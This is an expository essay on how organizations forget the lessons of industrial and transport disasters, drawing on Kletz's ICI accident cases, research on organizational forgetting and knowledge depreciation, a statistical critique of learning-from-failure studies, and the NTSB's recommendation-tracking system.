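# How institutions remember disasters: investigation boards, lesson libraries, teaching and commemoration

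## Why organizations forget what disasters taught them

Institutional memory is the knowledge and practices that an organization can still use after the people who acquired them have left. Trevor Kletz spent thirty-eight years at the British chemical company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), some of them as a safety adviser. "Organisations have no memory," he wrote in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993); "only people have memories and they move on." Kletz thought that industrial accidents seldom come from a lack of knowledge. Usually somebody, often in the same company, has already worked out what causes such an accident and how to prevent it, but the people running the plant do not know this or do not act on it.

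In *Some accidents which have recurred after ten or more years*, Kletz (1976) wrote up discussions of old accidents that managers and engineers in ICI's petrochemicals division held nearly every week from January to August 1976. The first of one pair of accidents happened in 1956, when the studs on a high-pressure pump failed and liquid propylene escaped into an unventilated building. The vapor drifted through an open door to a furnace about 250 feet away, and the fire burned four men badly. ICI spent £300,000 moving the pumps to an open-sided building where small leaks could disperse, surrounding them with a steam curtain, and installing gas detectors and remotely operated valves. In 1969, in another part of the company, ethylene leaked from a pipe joint under a compressor house, where the ventilation was also poor. The explosion killed four men, and ICI had to rebuild half the building.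 The recommendations for future plants were similar to the changes made after the 1956 fire: an open-sided building, a water curtain, gas detectors and remotely operated valves.

Researchers have only recently begun to develop terms for how organizations forget. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing organizational forgetting in a crisis context*, defines organizational forgetting as the unintended loss of knowledge or practices that an organization once had. Every organization forgets some things, but organizational amnesia is a more serious condition, a lasting inability to retain critical lessons, so that the organization loses them repeatedly. Broekema concedes that these terms are partly metaphorical, since an organization has no mind. Stark (2020), in *Institutional Amnesia and Humanitarian Disaster Management*, locates an organization's knowledge in experienced staff, records, standard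 procedures, the stories colleagues tell, and outside bodies such as professional associations.

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. Kletz (2008), in *Accidents of the next 15 years?*, complained that these are "actually near accidents". Disasters are rare, so an organization that learns only from its own disasters has very little to learn from, and near-misses give it more cases to study.

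### Three failures that look alike

Accidents sometimes recur because the organization never learned the lesson, not because it forgot it. In 1965 an ICI operator began to open the door of a pressure filter before releasing the pressure inside, and the door crushed him to death. The company changed the handle so that operators no longer stood in front of the door. It did not fit a door that first opens only a quarter of an inch, so that the pressure escapes before anyone can open the door fully, which is what Kletz's colleagues would have recommended by 1976. Nine years after the operator's death, a driver started to open the manhole on a road tanker that still held compressed air. The cover blew open and threw him off the tanker, and the fall killed him. ICI fitted two-stage covers to the tankers only after this second death.

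Organizations learn other lessons and then lose them. In 1928, at the Billingham factory, gas leaked through a closed valve into a main that men were modifying, and the explosion killed one of them. The accident report warned against relying on any gas valve and recommended slip-plates, solid plates that fitters insert at a pipe joint to block the flow. In 1967 a fitter took the cover off a large pump whose suction valve someone had left open. Hot oil came out and caught fire, and three men died. Nobody had fitted a slip-plate, because it was not the custom to fit one. Kletz later came across the 1928 report in the files. He could not find out when or why the practice had lapsed, but he guessed that the men who remembered the explosion had left and their successors saw slip-plates only as extra work.

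Organizations also keep some lessons without acting on them. Between 1958 and 1987 the London Underground had an average of 20 escalator fires a year. Staff called them "smoulderings" and, because none had killed anyone, came to treat them almost casually. According to New Scientist's *Safety and the short-term memory* (1993), a review of Kletz's book, nobody carried out the recommendations that followed earlier fires. In 1987 a lighted match set fire to grease and dust on the running track of an escalator at King's Cross station, and 31 people died.

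Kletz describes a smaller case. After a fire at Feyzin killed 18 people in 1966, one company wrote standards for equipment handling liquefied petroleum gas, publicized them, inspected its plants and spent £30,000 on improving one of them. Someone at that plant nevertheless screwed a brass valve meant for domestic water and central heating onto a gas line. The supervisor, the men who used the valve and everyone who walked past it noticed nothing wrong.

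It matters which of these failures occurred because each needs a different remedy. A better investigation helps when nobody has drawn the lesson, but does little for an organization that has filed away a good report and forgotten it. When people know the recommendation but don't carry it out, a better archive won't help either, and someone needs the authority to insist. Stark argues that students of crises habitually diagnose a failure to learn when the organization did learn but gradually lost the lesson. The 1969 explosion shows how hard it can be to tell these failures apart. Kletz commented that the company still had the information from 1956, but one part of it had either failed to pass the information to another or passed it to people who did not see that a fire in liquid propylene had anything to do with ethylene gas.

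Kletz chose these pairs of accidents because the second repeated the first. The pairs show that organizations forget lessons, but not how often a remembered lesson prevented a second accident.

### How lessons drain away

Broekema collects seven explanations from the research literature. He has not tested them and expects them to overlap, but the ICI cases illustrate most of them.

Four of the reasons organizations forget concern how they handle a single lesson. One is poor dissemination, where the knowledge exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. In 1948 a blockage in a sampling line at ICI cleared suddenly, and a pipe swung round and fatally injured a chargehand. The main recommendation was to adequately heat any plant handling materials that are solid at ordinary temperatures. A second accident happened twenty years later and 200 yards away, under different management, and nobody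 involved had heard of the first. A product that melts at 100°C blocked the unheated vent of a storage tank, and compressed air burst the tank, killing two men.

Some lessons are understood but never lead to a changed plan, procedure or piece of equipment. By the time an inquiry reports, the public may have lost interest, and managers criticized in the press may be too busy protecting their reputations to learn anything. Physical obstacles can also keep a lesson from being applied. Kletz's group suspected that slip-plating had lapsed after 1928 partly because engineers designed plants with nowhere to insert the plates.

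Crisis lessons are harder to store than most knowledge because they may go unused for decades. Written records last, but Broekema doubts that they can hold complex lessons. Experienced people can retain such lessons if they practice. Even a well-stored lesson is useless unless people retrieve it, which means finding and applying it when they face a relevant decision. In *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organizations learn, Levitt and March (1988) observed that people most easily recall routines they have used recently and often. People seldom use lessons about rare accidents, so these are harder to recall. They must also recognize that a lesson applies to the situation they are in. ICI widely publicized the 1969 ethylene explosion, but in 1971 another explosion occurred in an unventilated compressor house. This one handled hydrogen, which many people believed was a different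 problem because it would disperse readily.

The remaining explanations concern changes in the organization and its environment. Staff turnover, the one Kletz had in mind, does most damage when many experienced people leave at once. Newcomers may also be unwilling to learn from the people they replace. Stark cites an account of a nurse on a Médecins Sans Frontières emergency project who noticed that the newly arrived doctor did not want to hear how his predecessors had done the job. Restructuring can destroy knowledge even if everyone stays, because it breaks up teams that hold some of that knowledge jointly. Finally, a new technology can make an old drill pointless, or a new crisis can draw attention away from the previous one.

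Broekema proposes that organizations learn and forget in a cycle, whereas much writing on organizational learning assumes that lessons accumulate. During a crisis and for a while afterwards, an organization learns more than it forgets. It then gradually loses those lessons until the next crisis, and how well it copes depends on how much it retained and how long the quiet lasted. Success in preventing accidents can therefore contribute to forgetting. MacLeod (2022), in *Accidents of the future*, notes that as a system becomes safer, its staff have less direct experience of its dangers and may grow more complacent.

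Forgetting also depends on how many groups a lesson has to pass through. Broekema expects the least forgetting where a single unit learns, stores and applies the lesson, especially if the same people do all three. He rates the risk as moderate when a different unit has to apply the lesson, high when separate units learn, store and apply it, and highest when an outside body, such as a public inquiry, discovers it. A lesson from outside must first enter the organization and then pass between its units, and part of it is liable to be lost at each handover. Broekema expects further losses where the parties rarely talk and differ in tasks, rank and language, as an inquiry and an operating crew usually do.

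British experience lends this some support. According to the Solicitors Journal, the Inquiries Act 2005 does not oblige anyone, including the government, even to respond to an inquiry's recommendations. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government has admitted that its predecessors too often failed to act on inquiry recommendations, and that errors and deaths followed. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) tracks 61 recommendations from the inquiry into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London. It lists 31 as complete and the rest as expected by the end of 2029, partly because some need new legislation. Recommendations that await legislation are delayed rather than forgotten, so this is only indirect evidence for Broekema's ranking.

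Stark, however, thinks that outside bodies often remember better than governments do, because they are under less pressure to keep reforming themselves. An outside body may therefore be good at preserving lessons even if it is poor at conveying them. It seems to help if the outsider stays involved. After the Black Saturday bushfires in Australia, an independent monitor published reports over five years on what had become of the royal commission's reforms. Britain has moved a little in that direction. According to MHCLG, the housing ministry, the government launched its first public record of inquiry recommendations in July 2025.

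### A valve rule over thirty years

These losses can combine without anyone behaving foolishly. Suppose a chemical plant moves liquid from a reactor to a storage tank through a pipe with a valve at the tank end. An operator opens the valve straight after a batch, while residue in the pipe is still giving off gas. A joint bursts, and the spray burns two people. The plant then requires operators to wait twenty minutes after each batch before opening the valve.

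For ten years nobody has to defend the rule, because the injured workers are still on the site and the foreman who pulled them clear tells the story to every newcomer. By year fifteen the foreman has retired, and the accident report has gone to a warehouse after a merger of departments. New operators still wait twenty minutes, but only because the rule is in the manual. In year twenty-eight a manager looking for lost production works out that waiting takes up an hour a day across three batches. Nobody can tell her what the wait is for, and the records of the past two decades show no accident at that valve, so she strikes the rule out. The residue gives off dangerous amounts of gas only when a batch has run unusually hot, so the change does no harm until year thirty, when a batch runs that hot.

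Her reasoning was sound on the evidence she had. A rule that works leaves the same clean record as a rule against a danger that does not exist. Levitt and March write that routines preserve "the lessons, but not the history", so people who did not live through the history inherit the routine without knowing the reason for it. Stark adds that the procedures most at risk of being lost are costly ones with no obvious connection to an organization's main business, which describes many safety rules.

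ICI's designers followed the 1956 recommendations on open-sided buildings until 1968, when they drew up an almost fully enclosed compressor house to reduce the noise in a neighboring workshop. They had forgotten why the earlier buildings were open. The contractors had just finished the building when the report on the 1969 explosion came out, and the walls quickly came down.

Kletz's group suggested simply adding a note to each standard explaining why the company adopted it. ICI did something similar after the pump fire of 1967. In *Safety Newsletter Number 10*, Kletz reminded readers of the new rule on slip-plates and locked valves and listed deaths it would have prevented. ICI also issued a report on the fire for anyone who did not know the reasons for the rule. But the danger remained across the industry, and in an article that MacLeod reprinted, Kletz was still predicting that during 1995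 someone would open up equipment that nobody had isolated.

### When forgetting is useful

Old lessons can become obsolete. If the imaginary plant had switched to a liquid that leaves no reactive residue, the manager would have been right to delete the rule. Kletz warned readers of his old newsletters that much of the advice was decades old and that better methods might exist. Broekema adds that an organization can hold and attend to only a limited amount, and that storing too many lessons makes it harder to find the right one in an emergency.

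An old lesson can also do harm. Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which an organization gets decent results from an inferior procedure, becomes more skilled at it, and so never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* argues that companies sometimes have to discard what they know to change. Broekema would call this deliberate discarding "unlearning", and he distinguishes it from forgetting, which is unintentional.

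In the valve case, the manager does the same thing whether the hazard is gone or merely forgotten. Only a record of the reason for the rule would let her tell which, so that she could keep the rule if the hazard remains and safely drop it if not.

### Devices against forgetting

Organizations and governments have created several ways to preserve lessons from disasters. An investigation board is a permanent body that establishes why accidents happened and is separate from those who regulate, prosecute or operate. It issues safety recommendations, which are formal proposals to named bodies. These proposals usually lack legal force, but the board records and tracks the responses. Near-miss reporting systems gather warnings before anyone is hurt. A lesson library is a searchable collection of accident accounts and the lessons drawn from them. In case teaching, people work through the decisions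 that led to a real accident, which may be one of their own organization's. Commemoration, through anniversaries, memorials, museums or preserved wreckage, reaches people who will never read the written records.

Kletz's newsletter at ICI began in 1968 with about 30 readers and had about 2,500 by the mid-1970s, both inside and outside the company. It described accidents and near-misses from many companies, and it had an index. Kletz urged managers to discuss the old cases every few years, because he thought people remember a discussion better than a lecture. He retired in 1982. His successor kept the newsletter going for eighteen months and then retired early, and ICI abandoned it after 171 issues. When the Institution of Chemical Engineers began putting all the issues online in 2008, Kletz wrote that most of the accidents in them were still happening.

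## How fast organizational lessons fade

Measuring how fast lessons usually fade requires records of many organizations over many years, including those that never had a second accident, so Kletz's pairs of accidents are not enough. Researchers have assembled such records for rocket launches, coal mines, drug companies and surgery. In several studies, they found that organizations became safer after a failure but that the improvement then wore off. In 2017, however, two economists showed that a regression common in this research can indicate learning where there is none.

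### Knowledge that loses a fixed share each year

Researchers call the gradual loss of experience knowledge depreciation, by analogy with machinery that loses value as it ages. The simplest model treats experience as a stock. Each year an organization keeps a share *r* of what it had and adds whatever it has newly learned:

stock this year = *r* × stock last year + new experience

The organization forgets nothing if *r*, the fraction of experience it retains from one year to the next, is 1, but old experience counts for less every year if *r* is lower. The half-life of that experience, the time until half of it has gone, is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*r*) years.

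In a 2010 study of orbital launches, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai estimated how quickly organizations lose what they learn. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they reviewed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Their logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, included a term for the depreciation of knowledge. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After one year, organizations retained 89 percent of the knowledge they had gained from failures, but only 34 percent of the knowledge from successes.

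If those shares stay the same every year, knowledge from failure has a half-life of about six years and knowledge from success one of about eight months. If a launch agency has learned from ten failures and then has no more, its knowledge from them falls to the equivalent of 8.9 failures after one year, 5.6 after five and 3.1 after ten. Knowledge from ten successes falls to the equivalent of 3.4 successes after one year and 0.4 after three. An agency that fails once a year never builds up more than about nine failures' worth of knowledge, because at that level it loses as much each year as it gains.

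Madsen and Desai think lessons from failure last longer because organizations want to fix the error, so they document the reasons for it and decide who was accountable. They don't do this after a successful launch. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success.

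These estimates concern what an organization learns from its own launches, but lessons can also fail to pass between organizations. The Space Review gives the example of two rockets launched from the same base more than twelve years apart. Chafed wiring destroyed the first, a Delta, in 1986. On the second, a Titan, a chafed wire briefly cut power to the guidance system, which reset its clock to zero. About 40 seconds into the flight, the rocket began the maneuver meant for just after liftoff and broke up. Different manufacturers had built the two rockets, and NASA had launched one and the Air Force the other, so the lesson could go unused even if neither organization forgot anything.

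### Coal mines after a death

Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) studied fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. His university, BYU, reports that the sample covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, and that a fatal accident reduced the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85 percent over the next two years. The effect then began to fade, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. Madsen had expected to find learning, but he was surprised that the effect faded so soon.

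This pattern fits the formula above poorly. A stock that loses a fixed share each year shrinks fastest at the start and never quite reaches zero, but the mines stayed much safer for two years and then lost the whole improvement in about three. A single half-life is only a rough summary of how a lesson fades.

Mines learned far less from minor accidents. A minor accident reduced the likelihood of a fatal accident at the same mine by 7 percent for a year, and then the effect disappeared. This gives little reason to hope that organizations will learn from small warnings on their own, and Madsen recommends that they study minor accidents more closely.

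Mines also learned a little from one another. A fatal accident reduced the likelihood of another at any US mine by about 2.5 to 3 percent. Madsen puts the average mine's risk at one fatal accident in 250 years, or 0.4 percent a year, so an 85 percent reduction at the mine where the accident happened prevents very few deaths. The sample had about 39 fatal accidents a year across the industry, and 2.5 percent of those is roughly one accident a year. Taken at face value, the small effect on other mines therefore saves many more lives than the large effect on the mine itself. Its timing also differs, as it grows stronger three or four years after the accident before tapering off. BYU attributes the delay to the time it takes to introduce new regulation.

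Madsen's data could not show why the lessons faded. He pointed to staff turnover, which in mining is 37 percent a year. If people leave at random, about 40 percent of those present at an accident remain after two years, and 10 percent after five. This roughly matches the rate of fading, but other explanations might fit too, such as inspectors turning their attention elsewhere.

A later study, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), found a different pattern in underground mines from 2000 to 2014. After a death at a mine, less severe accidents there fell by 14 percent, but severe accidents did not change significantly. Government inspections were 23 percent above average in the second year after the death, while penalties and recorded violations rose only in the first year.

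The two studies overlap by only seven years, and Madsen's covered coal mines generally. Deaths are also so rare that a real reduction can fail to be statistically significant. Still, if a death at a mine typically cut the risk of another by 85 percent, some sign of it should appear here. The 85 percent figure needs a second confirmation before anyone relies on it.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues did find large effects after disasters, which they define as accidents that kill at least five people. In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state had 83 percent fewer deaths per hour worked and 17 percent fewer of the less severe accidents. They also produced 11 percent less coal per hour. The researchers found no significant sign that accident rates had already begun to change before the disasters. But the result depends on only five mines that had a disaster.

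In their model, managers already know how to make a mine safer, so the improvement is not learning in the usual sense. A nearby disaster persuades managers that the next accident will cost them more, and they put more labor into safety and less into digging coal. The number of managers in a state's coal industry rose by 41 percent in the second year after a disaster, although government inspections of the other mines did not increase. On this account, a lesson may fade because people return to their old priorities, even though they still remember the accident.

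### Swings between safety and innovation

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, also attribute forgetting to competition between goals. They developed their theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on companies that introduced drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. They argue that a serious error pushes a company toward safety and away from its other aims. As the effect weakens, the company returns to those aims, and the resulting activities lead to the next error.

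The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error, such as a withdrawal from the market for safety reasons, a refusal by the Food and Drug Administration to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning on a label. The researchers measured attention to innovation by patent applications, and attention to safety by drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more testing and publishing, but this caution declined over time.

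The study therefore tracks what companies paid attention to, and more testing does not necessarily mean safer drugs. A company whose product has just received a warning may also run trials because regulators ask for them, then stop once the regulators are satisfied. Polidoro says no company in the sample was equally good at safety and innovation. That may be harder in the drug industry than elsewhere. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite a study of nuclear power plants that became both safer and more efficient after electricity markets were restructured.

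Broekema lists most of the causes of forgetting that Haunschild and her colleagues do, but not pressure from investors. The drug study adds that forgetting and pursuing other goals can be the same process.

### What employees remember after three years

All these studies infer memory from what organizations did. Barry Throness, of the oil and gas company ConocoPhillips Canada, tried to measure it more directly. According to *How to Communicate Accidents*, a leaflet from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, he took incidents from his company's safety database and interviewed employees to see which ones they remembered. After three years, employees had almost completely forgotten the incidents, even when the company had circulated extensive written accounts and redesigned its training. The few who still remembered an incident had either been directly involved or been responsible for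 the corrective actions.

Many people now repeat as a rule that corporate memory lasts three years, which is more than the evidence supports. Throness studied one company, and the Larkin Communication leaflet that cites his finding does not give the number of people he interviewed. Larkin used the finding to argue for dramatic illustrations in accident reports. The abstract of *Keeping the memory alive, preventing memory loss that contributes to process safety* (Throness, 2014) describes a different part of the work. Throness analyzed the company's investigation reports to see how often incidents had causes that the company should already have known about, and concluded that memory loss was very widespread.

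The interviews also measured individual recall, but a company can keep a safeguard after everyone has forgotten the accident behind it. The safeguard is then easy to remove, as in the valve example. In the interviews, the people who had carried out the corrective actions remembered, so giving more employees a part in that work might preserve a lesson better than sending them another report, although Throness did not test this.

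### Learning found in random data

Studies based on interviews and observation have long been gloomier than statistical studies about how well organizations learn from failure. Executives typically told Amy Edmondson that 2 to 5 percent of the failures in their organizations deserved blame, but that 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. People who expect blame tend not to report failures, and organizations don't learn from failures that go unreported. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, suspected that the usual statistical method explained part of the disagreement between the two kinds of study.

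That method predicts the outcome of each attempt, such as a launch or an operation, from two running totals:

chance of failure now = *a* + *b* × (past successes) + *c* × (past failures)

If *c* is negative, each past failure is associated with a lower chance of failing now, and researchers conclude that the organization learned from failure. To test that inference, Bennett and Snyder simulated an organization that learns nothing and makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failing regardless of what happened before. In one simulation six attempts failed, yet the regression estimated that each failure lowered the chance of another failure by about 3 percentage points and that each success raised it slightly. Both estimates were statistically significant.

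There are two reasons for this. Bennett and Snyder call the first the induced slope effect, which can be seen by grouping the attempts by the number of earlier failures. In their example the first failure occurred on attempt 11, so attempts 1 to 11 all have zero past failures, while their past successes rise from 0 to 10. The only failure in this group comes at the end, when the number of past successes is highest. The next group runs from attempt 12 to the second failure, which again comes last. Because every group except perhaps the final one ends with its only failure, failure within these groups goes with more past successes, and the coefficient on successes comes out positive. But the true failure rate is constant, so something has to offset this upward slope as successes accumulate. The only other variable is the number of past failures, which gets a negative coefficient that a researcher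 would read as learning from failure.

The second problem is the significance test. Researchers usually accept a result if its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When there is no real effect, this should happen by chance only 5 percent of the time. The rule assumes that the influence of old events fades, but nothing drops out of a running total, so an unlucky early run affects every later value. Statisticians say such a series has a unit root. In Bennett and Snyder's simulations, values beyond 1.96 occurred closer to half the time. They compare the mistake to reading a temperature in Fahrenheit and looking it up on a Celsius chart.

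Replacing the total number of successes with the organization's age or its total number of attempts does not solve the problem, since both rise along with it. Bennett and Snyder instead recommend counting only the failures among the last few attempts, such as the last five. Old events then drop out of the count, and without a total of successes there is no induced slope. In simulations without learning, this method gave an average estimate of zero. In simulations where each recent failure lowered the risk by one percentage point, its estimates were correct on average.

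Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011, using a national database that records the dates of operations and deaths. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died on the day of the operation or the day after. The usual regression appeared to show strong learning across 41,704 transplants at 99 centers. Each earlier death was associated with a drop in risk of about 0.17 percentage points. When they assigned the deaths to patients at random, the apparent drop was twice as large.

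Applying the corrected method to all of the nearly 112,000 transplants produced no direct evidence of learning. If the previous patient at a center had died within a day, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher than the normal risk of a little over 1 percent. Deaths among the nine transplants before that were generally not associated with the next patient's outcome.

This is good evidence against an immediate improvement after a death, but it has limits. The records identify the center but not the surgeon, so the next operation may have involved a different team. Two deaths in a row may also share a cause, such as a problem in the operating room that nobody had yet found. Centers performed a transplant about every nine days on average, so the ten previous operations cover only about three months. The test could therefore miss an improvement at a center that spent a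 year redesigning its procedures after a death. It also can't show whether a lesson lasts three years or six.

### Which findings the objection affects

Bennett and Snyder name four studies that used similar regressions, one each on railroads, airlines, satellite launches and heart surgeons, but they did not rerun any of them. They say their results do not necessarily refute such studies, because extra controls or changes to the variables may reduce both problems.

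Madsen and Desai's launch study looks vulnerable. They found that organizations learned from failure and hardly at all from success, which is roughly what the regression finds in random data. Their depreciation term may help, since a total that loses 11 percent a year gradually gives old events less weight, but it would not necessarily remove the slope that the regression creates. Running their exact model on simulated launches with no learning would test this. Until someone does that, the two half-lives, one of six years and the other of eight months, are better treated as illustrations of depreciation than as measurements of it.

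*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures and found that they improved after their own successes and did worse after their own failures. The induced slope is unlikely to have produced this result, because it pushes results in the opposite direction.

Madsen's mine study and the drug-company study are not among the four. Both report how behavior changed in the years after an event, which is closer to what Bennett and Snyder recommend, but they would have the same problem if their regressions also relied on running totals. Gowrisankaran and colleagues avoided it by looking only at deaths and disasters in the previous two years. The objection does not apply to Throness's interviews. The best statistical support for a temporary improvement therefore comes from coal mines, and it is stronger for the effect of a disaster on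 neighboring mines than for the effect of a death on the mine where it happened.

Later studies of surgery disagree about how performance changes right after a failure. van Gestel, Müller and Bosmans (2018) studied the first 860 operations in Belgium to replace a heart valve through a catheter, using methods that allow for one outcome influencing the next. They found that a patient's death made the next patient more likely to survive. Healthcare Economist (2018) quotes the reduction in the risk of death as 6 to 11 percentage points, a very large effect, but it was short-lived and did not change how quickly surgeons improved with experience. The Rotterdam School of Management (2021) describes research in which surgical teams instead performed worse right after a death but better in the long term. If transplant teams follow that pattern, Bennett and Snyder's test would have detected only the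 initial decline, not the later improvement.

People may eventually stop learning from repeated failure. Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures?*, studied 307 heart surgeons at 133 hospitals in California between 2003 and 2018. The surgeons learned from their failures up to a threshold and then stopped. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the threshold was higher for surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn. A model with a fixed rate of depreciation cannot account for this, because it assumes that organizations and people keep absorbing lessons at the same rate however many failures they have had.

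Desai and Madsen returned to rocket launches in *Take Your Time?* (2022), which used the industry's whole history from 1957 to 2017 to study how the interval between launches affects learning. Organizations generally learned more when they launched in quicker succession, but they did better with a slower pace after a recent failure or when a launch was novel or complex. This fits the idea that knowledge decays during idle periods but that people need time to work out what a failure means. It does not settle the dispute over the 2010 study, because the best interval between launches does not show how long a lesson lasts.

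The journal that published Bennett and Snyder's criticism gave it the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*. The prize committee warned that the same regression is widespread in research on company mergers, alliances and managers' experience, and wrote that without the proposed corrections, qualitative studies are more informative than the large statistical ones. Economists still lack a settled rate of forgetting for the launch industry. In *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) modeled how American rocket companies gain and lose know-how, but they chose the rate of forgetting instead of estimating it from the launches.

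## The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the more serious accidents on railroads, highways, waterways and pipelines. To keep safety improvements from fading as they did in Madsen's coal mines, the NTSB records every change it recommends and pursues it, sometimes for decades, until somebody makes the change or the board concludes that nobody will.

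### Separating investigators from regulators

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* traces the board's origins to 1926, when Congress told the Department of Commerce to find the causes of aircraft accidents. In 1967 Congress gathered the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and created the NTSB within it. Congress expected one body covering all kinds of transport to improve safety more than separate agencies could. But the investigators now belonged to the department whose rules they might have to criticize. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the NTSB from the department because Congress had concluded that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

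An accident can reveal that a regulator wrote a weak rule or failed to enforce a good one. A regulator that investigates such an accident has a reason to look for the cause elsewhere, and even an honest one may not notice a flaw in its own rules.

The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had 416 employees in September 2025, down from a high of 445 the year before, and a budget of $145 million. It takes on more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States each year.

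### From a missing door plug to 19 recommendations

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use as an exit. Eight of the 177 people aboard suffered minor injuries.

An NTSB investigation begins with a launch, in which the board sends a team to the scene. When a board member goes along as spokesperson, staff in Washington write a one- or two-page summary of similar accidents, earlier investigations and relevant recommendations. They wrote 11 in 2025. Investigators get the old lessons from these summaries as they start work, so they don't have to remember to look for them.

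The NTSB then names parties to the investigation. These are organizations with technical knowledge of the vehicle or operation, typically the manufacturer, operator, unions and regulator. Boeing, Alaska Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were all parties in this case. Parties lend specialists to the groups that collect facts, and they sign an agreement that only the NTSB may release information. They can propose findings, but the board's staff do the analysis. The board can also subpoena evidence, and it reads flight recorders and examines broken parts in its laboratories.

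The NTSB puts the evidence in a public docket, a file of interview transcripts, photographs, test results and factual reports. In the Alaska Airlines case, it opened the docket for a public hearing in August 2024, more than ten months before it ruled on the cause. Outsiders could therefore compare the board's conclusions with the evidence.

The board adopted its final report in June 2025. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the airplane. Workers at the factory had opened the plug without making the required record and then closed it without the bolts. The board's statement of probable cause, its formal finding on why the accident happened, was that Boeing had failed to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the procedure for removing parts. The FAA contributed because its inspections and audits had not made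 Boeing fix repeated problems with that procedure. The NTSB also criticized how Boeing had managed a decline in its workers' experience, which is one way organizations forget.

The investigation produced 19 new safety recommendations, and the board repeated five old ones to the FAA and three airline associations. The investigation took almost 18 months, but the NTSB can make urgent recommendations much sooner, as it did less than six weeks after the 2025 midair collision over Washington.

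Boeing had therefore helped to investigate an accident for which it might be to blame. A company in that position could steer investigators toward a convenient explanation or use what it learns to prepare for lawsuits. The NTSB accepts this risk because few people know an aircraft as well as those who built it, and a staff of about 400 cannot include experts on every vehicle. The safeguards had some effect in this case. When Boeing gave reporters unreleased details in June 2024, the board cut off its access to information from the investigation. The final report blamed two of the parties, Boeing and the FAA. Parties could still influence other investigations in subtler ways, because they help gather the facts on which the board relies.

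### Findings without legal force

The NTSB cannot regulate transport or take enforcement action, which protects its independence. A board that wrote safety rules would eventually have to investigate an accident that its own rules had failed to prevent. The NTSB's one judicial task is to hear appeals from pilots, mechanics and others whom the FAA has penalized, but it does not bring those cases itself.

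The U.S. Code also bars any part of a board report from evidence in a civil action for damages arising from a matter in the report. If courts used the probable cause to decide who had to pay, companies would have more reason to withhold evidence and fight over the wording. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) applies the ban to reports containing the board's determinations, and one stated purpose of the surrounding rules on testimony by NTSB employees is to protect the board's impartiality.

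Courts treat the investigators' factual reports differently from the board's own report. The law firm Alan Armstrong Law quotes a federal appeals court's view that because litigants can use the factual reports, the ban on the board's own report needs no exception. A crash victim's lawyer can therefore use the investigators' measurements but has to prove the cause independently. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge threw out both an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

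### How a recommendation works as memory

Every recommendation has a number and a named addressee, which may be a regulator, a state, a company, a union or a trade association. R-70-20, for example, was a railroad recommendation from 1970. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation’s responses to safety recommendations* requires the secretary to answer in writing within 90 days. PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §1135* explains that the secretary must also report on recommendations that the department has refused or not finished adopting, with reasons for refusals and missed deadlines. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) sets a 30-day limit for answering urgent recommendations and requires the department's agencies to send regular written updates on every open one.

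This duty to reply applies to the secretary but not to private companies. Between October 2024 and September 2025, NTSB staff followed up 138 times by phone or email with recipients who had not answered. When a reply arrives, the staff assess it and draft a letter for the board members to approve. The letter gives the recommendation a status, such as "Open–Unacceptable Response" or "Closed–Acceptable Action". The NTSB publishes these records in a searchable database.

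The record of a recommendation does not depend on anyone at the receiving organization remembering the accident. If a regulator's entire staff changed, the new staff would still have a numbered open item and its past correspondence. Recommendations can take years to carry out, even when the recipient is willing. In December 2019, the NTSB announced that two New York commuter railroads had carried out recommendations arising from five accidents in 2013 and 2014 (NTSB, 2019).

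By September 30, 2025, the board had issued 15,682 recommendations, and 1,143 were still open. Of the open recommendations, 454 concerned highways, 300 aviation and 250 railroads. The NTSB says that recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. During 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations and closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable.

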